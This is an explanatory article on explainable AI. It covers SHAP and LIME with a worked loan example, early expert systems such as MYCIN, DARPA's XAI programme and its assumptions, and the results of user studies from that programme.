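# Explainable AI as policy and business case: DARPA's programme, industry white papers and the evidence from users

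## What explainable AI means and whom an explanation is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) covers AI systems, and methods added to them, that are designed to help people understand why a system produced an output and how it will behave. The idea goes back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s. It gained a dedicated research programme after 2016, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, asked for systems that could give users their rationale, their strengths and weaknesses, and some idea of their future behaviour. Consultancies and software vendors began using explanation as a selling point, and lawmakers gave some people a right to it. An intelligence analyst, a software buyer and a person refused a loan need different things from an explanation, and researchers have developed terms that help to distinguish those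 needs.

### Black boxes and the ways around them

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote, whereas a machine learning model is built from examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs fit past data. Any single number may not correspond to something a person would recognise, such as income or a late payment. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, sometimes a thousand, and a person can follow any one tree without understanding the combined result. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed random forests and deep neural networks among the techniques that had made AI more effective and less explainable.

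Such a model is usually called a "black box". *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, defines a black box as a model whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand, or one that is proprietary. Its example of a proprietary model comes from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a model from an outside company. Disclosure would remove the secrecy of a proprietary model, but it does little to make a complicated one understandable. A bank could publish every number in a neural network and its customers would still not understand how the network works.

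A developer can use an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its reasoning directly, such as a short list of rules. Or she can keep a complex black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, a separate account of what the model did, produced afterwards. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while a complex model needs a simpler approximation to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and that designers in these fields should build interpretable models from the start.

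Her advice helps only where an interpretable model is accurate enough for the job, and "interpretable" is a relative term. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can be expected to understand even this textbook example of a simple model when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to the answer.

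Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of a particular loan applicant, while a global explanation describes which inputs raise or lower the chances of approval across all applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against reading one as the other, since an input that matters greatly overall may hardly matter in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, a past bankruptcy might be the main reason for refusing the few applicants who have one but have little effect across all applicants.

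### One refusal, explained two ways

For example, a lender might use a model that scores applicants on two inputs, income and debt, and approve anyone who scores 0.60 or more. The average score is 0.50. One applicant scores 0.55, so the lender refuses her. Someone would expect her to score 0.60 if they knew only her income, or 0.40 if they knew only her debt.

Feature attribution is a post hoc explanation that scores how much each input contributed to an output. However, an input's contribution depends on which other inputs are already known. For example, a person's income might move an estimate by 0.10 if it is considered first, but by 0.15 if it is considered after her debt. One solution is to average the contributions from both orders.

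| Order in which the inputs come in | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 |
| Debt, then income | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.125 | −0.075 |

Income gets +0.125 and debt −0.075, which sum to 0.05, the difference between her score and the average. The averaging matters because the inputs interact. Alone, income raises the score by 0.10 and debt lowers it by 0.10, so adding these effects would leave her at the average. Together they put her 0.05 above it, and the method splits that 0.05 evenly, adding 0.025 to each.

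Lundberg and Lee called this method SHAP, after Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. They showed that no other attribution of this additive kind has three properties at once:

- The scores, added to the average, give the model's actual output.
- An input that is missing from the case scores zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes as much as before or more, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score does not fall.

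These guarantees cover the arithmetic, not how to work out what somebody "who knew only her income" would expect. SHAP defines that expectation as the model's average score over people with that income. This average is hard to compute exactly, so software often assumes that the inputs vary independently and pairs her income with debts drawn from everybody. If high earners tend to borrow more, some of those pairings describe combinations that rarely occur, and the attribution partly reflects how the model treats them. The number of orders also grows quickly, from two for two inputs to more than 3.6 million for ten, so programs sample them or use a shortcut.

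The other well-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. SHAP instead averages each feature's effect over the different orders in which features can be added, so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output. Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual settings, the scores can fail to add up in this way, or a feature's score can fall when the model is changed to rely on that feature more.

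The applicant may find neither list of scores relevant. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the system to give another output. For example, with average debt, her score would have been 0.60 and the lender would have approved the loan. She could not have calculated this from the attribution. Removing debt's −0.075 suggests a score of 0.625, but −0.075 is an average over two orders and does not predict the effect of changing the debt. The 0.60 is also a simplification, because it is strictly the average score of people with her income. It equals the score at average debt only if debt is unrelated to income and the model's response to debt is linear. Before promising her a result, a lender should run the model again with the new debt figure.

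Both kinds of explanation are only as good as their match to what the model computed, which researchers call faithfulness. Plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation, is a separate property. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes an additional program that learns from explanations written by humans. It can produce a reason that sounds good but may have played no part in the model's output. If the lender added such a program, it might tell the applicant that she had changed jobs too often, which would sound sensible even though the lender's model has no input for jobs. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

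The same problem arises when language models give fluent reasons for their own answers. It is hard to check whether those reasons faithfully describe the decision process because nobody can observe that process directly. Researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

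### Who is asking

Four people might study this refusal, and no single explanation would serve them all.

The developer needs to examine many cases to check whether the model has learned something sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on examples it had not been trained on. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier was accurate on the test examples but would not have been as accurate on other text. A developer at the lender would look for similar accidental correlations, such as a customer number that happens to track repayment.

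The loan officer is the end user, who must decide whether to act on the model's output. DARPA aimed its programme at people in this position. Its example was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm recommended some activity for further investigation. Knowing that debt lowered the score helps the loan officer if she also has information the model lacked, for example that the applicant repaid half of the debt last week. It would help her more to know which sorts of applicant the model tends to misjudge, but she cannot learn that from an attribution for one case.

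The applicant is the affected person and never operates the system. She wants to know whether the lender had the right facts about her and what she could change. The counterfactual helps her more than a pair of decimals if she can act on it. A counterfactual such as "with a higher income" would not help her much.

A regulator cares less about this refusal than about the lender's thousands of other decisions. It needs to know whether the lender treats similar people alike and whether the reasons in its letters are the ones the model used. An explanation that is merely plausible is useless for checking this. The regulator may need access to the model itself, which the applicant would have no use for and the lender may prefer to keep secret.

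### What an explanation might achieve

If the loan officer gets an explanation with every score, she might like the explanations, understand the system better, make better decisions, or learn when to rely on it. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, treat them as separate measurements: satisfaction, mental model, task performance and appropriate trust.

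Explanation satisfaction is how clear, complete and useful a user says the explanations are, and a questionnaire can measure it. A user's mental model is their own picture of how the system works, and researchers can test it by asking the user to predict what the system will do with the next case. People can feel that they understand a system and still fail that test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improved people's own sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their measured understanding.

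Better decisions would mean fewer bad loans and fewer refusals of good customers. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An officer's decisions can improve even when her reliance is not appropriate. Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the officer, working alone, in 70. If persuasive explanations lead her to accept every score, she gets 80 right, but she also follows the model into all 20 of its mistakes, probably including some she would have caught by herself. This overreliance would count as a success in a study that measured trust by how often users agree with the system, one of the measures that Rong and colleagues list.

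In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe wrote in 1982 that good explanations in a medical program help its builders find errors, assure users that the reasoning is logical, persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teach them what they do not know. Persuasion is welcome when the advice is right, but a persuasive explanation will also lead users to accept wrong advice unless something in it lets them recognise that the advice is wrong.

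### Explanation before 2016

The medical programs that Wallis and Shortliffe had in mind were expert systems, which reason from rules that specialists supply. The best known is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes its explanations. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed in English the rule it was trying to apply. MYCIN had already established three properties of the organism, and under the rule, if the infection had not begun in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. The doctor could then type HOW to see the grounds for any of those properties. MYCIN answered "You said so" for one of them, a laboratory stain that the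 doctor had entered earlier.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on computer consultation systems from −2 to +2. The ability to explain advice came first, at 1.42, while "should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45. Most of the sample (85) had signed up for a course on medical computing, but the demands did not differ noticeably between groups of physicians. The survey recorded what physicians said they wanted and did not test whether explanations helped.

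MYCIN's explanations were faithful, since the program printed the same rules it ran, but they still disappointed. Clancey describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* how they fell short when he tried to teach medical students with them. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but MYCIN did not contain that reason. The program also could not justify the order of its questions, which often depended only on the order in which people had typed in the rules.

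*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the same gap. In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. One of them asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A trace of the program's steps could show that it had cut a dose but not why that was reasonable, because the program did not contain the reasons for its steps. Swartout's solution was a second program that wrote the dosing program from medical facts and principles and recorded its reasons for each step. DARPA funded later work in this line, the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which Swartout, Paris and Moore described in *Explanations in knowledge systems* (1991).

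Gilbert's (1989) review of the field, *Explanation and dialogue*, found other problems with the early traces: they followed the layout of the program's knowledge instead of the user's train of thought, repeated themselves, gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview, and ignored what the user already knew. Gilbert thought the traces helped engineers debug the system but had limited value for the typical user. Wallis and Shortliffe had tried to account for users' knowledge by letting them rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, so that the program could skip steps that were too simple or too complex.

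*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) uses the phrase "explainable AI" and describes Full Spectrum Command, a military training game in which a US Army captain directs about 120 simulated soldiers. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The designers had removed explanations for smaller units, partly because these exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. They had not yet evaluated the explanations with users. They said the main weakness was that a player could not find out why he had to secure the perimeter before assaulting a building. The program stored the sequence of steps without the reason for it, just as MYCIN had stored the tetracycline rule without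 its reason.

DARPA cited that paper in 2016 as early work on explanation. By then the most effective systems learned from data, and a neural network has no list of rules to print.

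## What DARPA asked for: the programme's founding documents

Early in the programme its manager, David Gunning, met US government intelligence analysts. One of them used software that recommended items for her to investigate. She had to put her name on any recommendation that went forward, and she would take the blame if it was a mistake. Gunning told her story in *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), an interview with the technology news site TechTalks.

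DARPA described this kind of work in the call for proposals it posted on 10 August 2016. The algorithms often raise false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out. They also become less accurate as new data start to differ from the data they learned from. For every item they recommend, the analyst has to take time to decide whether it supports or contradicts her hypothesis. DARPA expected effective explanations to help greatly with all of this.

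Gunning presented the plan to prospective bidders on 11 August, and two weeks later the agency published its answers to their questions. He and David Aha, of the Naval Research Laboratory, described the programme again in 2019, when the first results were coming in. These documents show fairly clearly what DARPA assumed, wanted to find out and chose not to study.

### The argument for explanation

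DARPA never set out its case as a numbered argument, but the steps were roughly these:

1. The most effective AI systems are opaque to the people who use them.
2. People who cannot see a system's rationale will trust it too much or too little, and so use it badly.
3. Explanations can supply the rationale and bring people's trust into line with how reliable the system is.
4. Explainable AI is therefore essential if the military is to make good use of AI.

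DARPA assumed that the best models were opaque. It wrote of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning illustrated with a chart labelled "notional". In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" such a tension. The programme did, however, set out to test whether researchers could make models more explainable while keeping them accurate, so it planned to compare each model with existing ones that could not produce explanations.

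DARPA offered the least evidence for its claim about misplaced trust. It wrote that the machine's inability to explain its decisions would limit its effectiveness, but cited no study. The claim is plausible and fits the analyst's complaint, but people sensibly rely on many things they cannot explain. An analyst who has checked a hundred recommendations has some idea of how often the algorithm is wrong, and perhaps on what sort of item, without knowing how it works. A track record is less useful when the system is new or its data are changing, and those were the situations DARPA had in mind. The experiments could test the claim indirectly, because some users would work without explanations. If those users already knew when to overrule the system, there would be little misplaced trust for explanations to correct.

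DARPA was paying to find out whether explanations improve people's understanding, decisions and trust. Gunning and Aha wrote that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but that the real test is how much its explanations help people, which takes psychological experiments to measure.

DARPA was less consistent about what sort of trust it wanted. The solicitation used the phrase "appropriately trust", and Gunning told TechTalks that a user should end up with "a much more calibrated idea of how to use the AI" instead of trusting or mistrusting it blindly. But DARPA's budget document, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), said systems had to explain themselves so that developers, users and senior leaders would "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) similarly reported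 that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail. Calibrated trust and confidence to deploy are largely the same aim when a system is good, but they conflict when it is bad, because an explanation that exposes its faults ought to make a senior leader less willing to deploy it.

Even complete success in the experiments would have shown only that explanation helps, not that it is essential. There are other grounds for relying on a machine, and DARPA was funding work on one of them. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* of February 2018 describes Assured Autonomy as "an outgrowth" of the explainable AI programme. Assured Autonomy aimed to guarantee safety properties of learning systems through formal verification and continual checks. An operator with a sound guarantee that a drone will stay inside its permitted area may not need to know why it chose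 a particular route.

### Six questions from the user

The programme was previously called Understanding Machine Intelligence. Gunning and Aha preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because the aim was to make systems understandable to people through effective explanations, and the team wanted to draw on the psychology of how people explain things. In his slides for bidders, Gunning expressed the aim as six questions a user might ask an AI system, each paired with what the user should be able to say if the programme succeeded. One slide also shows a video still with the caption "Two trucks performing a loading activity". The answers in the last column below are invented, based on that caption.

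| The user asks | The user should come to say | What the analyst might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why | Two people moved crates between the trucks |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not | A repair crew would have opened a bonnet |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed | In daylight, with vehicles in full view |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail | At night and in snow |
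| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you | This clip is from a clear morning, so probably here |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred | It took a shadow for a second truck |

A feature attribution, or a heat map showing which parts of an image mattered, partly answers "Why did you do that?" but offers little beyond that. To learn that the system fails at night, the analyst has to see how it performs on many clips or hear from someone who has tested it. To know when to trust it, she has to combine that knowledge with the case in front of her, and notice that this clip was filmed on a clear morning. A system can also help her decide when to trust it by reporting its confidence, without giving any reasons. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for bidders, confirmed that the agency expected systems to convey their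 uncertainty.

In the last row of the table, the user asks how to correct an error but learns only why it happened. A system that mistakes a shadow for a truck today will do so again tomorrow unless the analyst can change the model or reach someone who can. DARPA acknowledged this, promising correction only "perhaps" and adding that it was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

### Three strategies for building it

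DARPA suggested three technical strategies and left bidders free to combine them or propose something else. It wanted a portfolio of methods so that later developers could choose how much accuracy and explainability a given job needed.

Deep explanation means changing a neural network so that it produces explanations as well as answers. One way to do this is to find parts of the network that respond to things people have names for. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. In Gunning and Aha's example, the system could then call an object a bicycle because it has both. Another way is to train a second network to write the explanations, much as other networks write captions for photographs. Gunning's programme update of November 2017 includes an example of this, a system that labels a bird a downy woodpecker and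 cites its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown.

The solicitation raised the possibility that the second network could explain the first one's decisions without anyone identifying the features the first one used. That saves work, but the explanation may not reflect how the first network reached its decision. The bird may well have a red spot on its crown, but the first network may have recognised it by the tree trunk it was sitting on.

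The interpretable-models strategy replaces the opaque model with one that people can follow. DARPA's examples included short lists of rules and richer models that represent causes or build up a scene from its parts. DARPA was willing to fund these even if they were less accurate. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked on models that combine logic with probability. It also planned an interface in which users could correct the model and add background knowledge, so the question about correcting errors got some attention.

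Model induction tests a model from outside, without changing it, to infer a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way, as LIME does. Researchers at Boston University built RISE, which varies an input image, measures how the output changes and draws a heat map of the regions that affected the output. Charles River Analytics, a research company, planned a more ambitious system. Gunning told TechTalks that it would run millions of simulated examples through a model, infer a probabilistic program that described the model's behaviour, and generate explanations from that program.

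Model induction works on almost any model, including those already in use, but its explanations describe an approximation of the model, which may be wrong about the original. DARPA also suggested that bidders might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Explanations produced this way may not give the system's real reasons.

Whichever strategy a team chose, it also had to build an explanation interface, the part of the system the user sees. DARPA gave the model and the interface equal weight, so each team needed specialists in human-computer interaction as well as machine learning. DARPA hoped for interfaces that let users ask follow-up questions and examine whatever puzzled them. When a bidder asked whether a single explanation without dialogue would do, DARPA said it would, "if you can provide the perfect explanation in one turn."

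### An analyst and an operator

Teams had to test their systems in at least one of two areas. In data analysis, a model classifies items or events in a mixture of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which ones to report or pursue. DARPA wanted problems whose explanations are not obvious from the video alone. In autonomy, a simulated machine such as a drone learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), and an operator then decides which missions to give it. DARPA was interested in the machine's higher-level choices, not its motor control.

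The analyst and the operator need explanations at different moments. The analyst needs one while deciding whether to act on a single item. In Gunning's plan, the operator gets the explanation in a review after the mission and uses it to judge what the machine will do next time, perhaps in conditions its designers never planned for. An explanation that accounts for one decision could serve the analyst well, but the operator has to generalise from it.

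Analysts were already using recommendation algorithms, but DARPA was still preparing for autonomous systems it expected to arrive. Gunning told TechTalks in 2019, speaking of autonomy, "We don't quite see that problem out in the field yet". Early test problems were therefore simulations, including one of a machine searching for lost hikers in a national park and another of driving. Of the 11 teams that DARPA chose to build systems, Gunning and Aha counted five working only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

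### The psychologists and the plan for testing

The twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), was to advise the other teams rather than build a system of its own. DARPA also asked it to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation and to turn the theories into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work. Computing programmes rarely set aside a whole team for this, and doing so addressed a weakness of the expert systems, whose builders had chosen whatever form of explanation they found convenient.

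The solicitation's schedule made it hard for the teams building the systems to use what the psychologists learned. The final summary of the theories was due after 12 months. By then, the builders would already have demonstrated their systems twice, and their first evaluation would be only two months away.

Gunning and Aha report IHMC's view that users can judge when to trust a system only if they explore how it makes decisions and how well it performs, especially in borderline cases, including how somebody could fool it. This takes more work than reading a reason attached to each output, and it is a lot to expect of an analyst with a queue of items to get through.

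DARPA listed five measures for the evaluations: satisfaction, users' mental model, task performance, trust and the correction of errors. The test of the mental model was the most detailed. It covered whether users understood single decisions and the model overall, could assess its strengths and weaknesses, and could predict what it would do and how to intervene. Trust got a single line, "Appropriate future use and trust", with no indication of how to measure it. Correcting errors came last and was marked "extra credit".

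The list did not include faithfulness. Asking users to predict the system's behaviour partly tests it, since users who have learned a false reason should predict badly, but this depends on the test cases. If the network recognises woodpeckers by tree trunks and the explanation mentions a red spot, a picture of a woodpecker on a lawn would expose the problem, but a test set in which every woodpecker sits on a trunk would not.

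Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the first round of evaluations. Users would work with the explainable system with full explanations, some explanations or none, or with a standard system that could not explain itself. Suppose users of the explainable system get 70 cases out of 100 right without explanations and 76 with them. If the standard system is more accurate and its users get 78 right, people would be better off using it, even though the explanations helped. A study that compared only full explanations with none would miss this.

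### Money and schedule

DARPA expected to fund about 8 to 12 teams to build systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. That implies a total of about $26 million to $96 million over four years, excluding funding for the psychologists. The actual contracts were towards the upper end of the range for each team. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, put the four-year contract for the team led by Charles River Analytics at close to $8 million, or nearly $2 million a year. Oregon State University received $6.5 million, according to *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research* (2017), or about $1.6 million a year over four years.

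Eleven teams at $1.6 million to $2 million each would cost $18 million to $22 million a year, and the budget documents are consistent with this. DARPA recorded $11.1 million for the 2017 fiscal year, when work began in May, and $18.4 million for 2018, down from the $23.8 million it had requested a year earlier. It requested $22 million for 2019.

In the first phase, planned to last 18 months, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own evaluation, following a template from the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator. In the second phase, of 30 months, the teams were to work on common problems and the laboratory was to do most of the evaluation. This order was sensible because the field was new and nobody yet knew what a good test looked like. Gunning told TechTalks that finding one was "not as obvious as you think it might be". But the earliest results would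 be self-assessed and hard to compare, because each team had picked its own problem.

### Who counted as the end user

DARPA aimed the programme at an end user who "depends on decisions, recommendations, or actions" of an AI system. Its examples are an analyst and a test operator, and the user in Gunning's diagrams always has a task to carry out with the system, which she is supposed to "effectively manage". Read literally, DARPA's description would also include a refused loan applicant, who depends on the lender's decision far more than the loan officer does. But unlike the users in the examples and diagrams, an applicant has no task to carry out with the system and does not manage it.

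In its answers to bidders' questions, DARPA narrowed its definition of the user to someone who is an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning or AI. Differences in expertise among users were "not critical to the program", and explanations did not have to be tailored to them. Everyone could get the same explanation at first, but users should be able to ask for more detail.

DARPA probably had practical reasons for this. It wanted to compare a dozen approaches, and the comparison would have become unmanageable if every team had also varied its explanations from person to person. Tailoring also requires the system to model its user, which is a research field of its own, and the solicitation ruled out work on user modelling and personalisation for its own sake. Letting users ask for detail is a simpler substitute, but it works less well for beginners than for people who know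 what they are missing. Reviewers of the old expert systems had complained about explanations that ignored what the user already knew, so DARPA was setting aside a problem the field had known about for decades.

The programme left out developers for a different reason. Gunning told TechTalks that new tools were already helping them inspect their models, and that he was glad the programme had not focused on that.

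The domain expert described in the answer sheet was also missing from the first experiments. Most of the early test subjects were college students or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who are plentiful and cheap to recruit. The teams mostly chose problems that needed little specialist knowledge, and the programme was unclassified, which kept real intelligence data out of it. Gunning hoped to move on to military personnel and unclassified satellite video later. An analyst has knowledge that the algorithm lacks, and this would greatly help her spot a bad reason. A student with a few minutes' training has little knowledge to check the system's explanation against, so results from students could overstate or understate the effect on analysts.

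One bidder asked whether the quality of an explanation depends on what the user already accepts as true. DARPA said no, and added that an explanation did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, only to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. This was sound as far as it went, because a team told to persuade users would have had an incentive to produce overreliance. But it left understandability as the standard, which an invented reason can meet.

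DARPA similarly limited the programme's work on trust. Research on how explanations create trust was in scope, while "the general problem of human-machine trust" was not. This kept the programme manageable, but it excluded most of the other reasons people rely on a machine or refuse to, such as its track record, their training, and what happens to them when it is wrong. The last of these was the problem for the analyst who would take the blame. A good explanation might let her catch a mistake before she signed, but it would not change her agency's rules about who answers for one. It could also leave her more exposed, since she would have seen the reasons and approved them anyway.

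The people described in the analyst's report do not appear in the documents as users. This is unsurprising in military intelligence, since an agency will not explain itself to the people it is watching. The omission matters more because DARPA soon described the need much more broadly. Its November 2017 update listed medicine, finance and law alongside military uses, but kept the same single user asking the same six questions. Patients, borrowers and defendants would also ask "How do I correct an error?", but a borrower would usually mean an error in her file, while Gunning meant one in the model.

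## What DARPA's teams found when they tested explanations on people

DARPA's teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people between 2017 and 2021. Matt Turek, who took over from Gunning as programme manager in 2019, reported the findings in a July 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

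Turek gave no effect sizes, and the findings pool very different experiments, because each of the eleven development teams had its own test problem. The teams shared a template that the psychologists at IHMC had helped the Naval Research Laboratory write. It had four conditions, ranging from full explanations to an ordinary system that gave none.

### How an explanation is supposed to help

Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, names the other members of the psychology team as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. This is the same William Clancey who had tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The computational model that DARPA wanted from the team proved too ambitious, and the psychologists produced a descriptive one instead. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set it out roughly like this:

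1. The user gets some instruction in the system and forms a first mental model of it.
2. The system gives her explanations. If they are good, she finds them satisfying.
3. She uses them to correct and extend her mental model.
4. With a better mental model, she does her task better and learns when to trust the system.
5. She comes to rely on it appropriately.

In theory, an analyst who sees several explanations in which the system has mistaken a shadow for a truck should begin to expect that mistake, check clips filmed in strong sunlight more carefully, and accept the others more quickly. Each step is a hypothesis, so the team wanted researchers to measure the steps separately. The analyst might like the explanations but learn nothing from them, or she might learn about the shadows but make the same decisions as before because she had always checked those clips.

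| What researchers measure | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Judges who did not build the system answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough |
| Satisfaction | Users rate seven statements from 1 to 5 after working with the system |
| Mental model | Users predict what the system will do, describe how it works, or look for mistakes in a description of it |
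| Performance | Researchers record users' successes, errors and speed |
| Trust and reliance | Users say, several times during the experiment, whether they trust the outputs and would follow the advice |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure. To develop the scale, the team asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which of nine candidate statements belonged in it. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The team had made the bad explanations sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors, so the test does not show how people would rate a clear, detailed but false explanation.

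The team acknowledged in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. One of the original nine statements was about whether the explanation helped the user judge when to trust the system and when not to. The published scale, which has seven statements, leaves it out, so a high score is little evidence that people rely on the system appropriately.

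The team recommended using more than one method to assess users' mental models, because the results can disagree. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. In other research, people ran a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. Researchers can also break an expert's explanation into parts and count how many appear in the user's account. The team's example, an explanation of cruise control, has ten concepts, such as the car's speed, and six statements connecting them. A driver could score well by repeating most of these and still not know what the car will do on a steep hill.

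Trust questionnaires have a similar limitation, because someone who completely trusts a faulty system will get a high score. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), the team wrote that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified.

Hoffman and colleagues also suggested that perhaps the most powerful test of a system is how easily prospective users can be persuaded to adopt it. This seems inconsistent with the rest of their advice, since they add that many users may be content with shallow explanations. They set no pass marks for any of the measures because what counts as good depends on the job. For example, they point out that a 90% success rate would be extraordinary for a spinal surgeon, but a rate just under 90% would get a carpal tunnel surgeon into trouble.

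### Four ways to explain a game

Oregon State University ran one of the programme's most informative experiments. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants. Each turn, the agent must attack something in one quadrant. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. The agent had learned by playing 30,000 games.

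An agent of this kind normally calculates one number for each possible action, the total score it expects from then on, and picks the action with the highest number. The researchers split this total into six types of points, such as those for destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and trained a separate neural network to predict each. The six predictions add up to the total. For example, if an attack is predicted to gain 120 points from damage to enemies and lose 30 from damage to friends, its total is 90, and the agent picks it over an attack with a total of 70. The researchers displayed the six predictions as "reward bars".

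Their second kind of explanation was a saliency map, a heat map of how much each object in the game affected the agent's predictions. To make one, the software changed an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and recalculated the predictions. The more the predictions changed, the brighter the object appeared.

The experiment had 124 participants in four groups, who saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. None was a computer science student or had taken an AI course, but 97 had spent at least ten hours playing strategy games. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end they wrote down how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked their answers against a list of four basic ideas, with small adjustments for extra insights and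 errors.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = .005), but people who saw only one did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a clear effect (p = .012) and the maps had a weaker one that could more easily be due to chance (p = .086).

Some of this improvement may have come from people repeating what was on the screen. One of the four basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the bars display expected scores. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. A better sign of understanding is that eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked at random during training. But about half of the 124 participants saw the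 bars, so most of those who did missed the flaw.

The predictions were a harder test because participants made each one before seeing the explanation for that decision. They had to generalise from earlier explanations, as DARPA's operator would when choosing a machine's next mission. No group improved over the session. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group got more than 25% right, the rate expected from guessing among four quadrants.

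At three of the decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with none did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the weakest enemy. A participant without explanations predicted this simply because that enemy had the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, which objects were friends, and how strong the enemies were, and got it wrong. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

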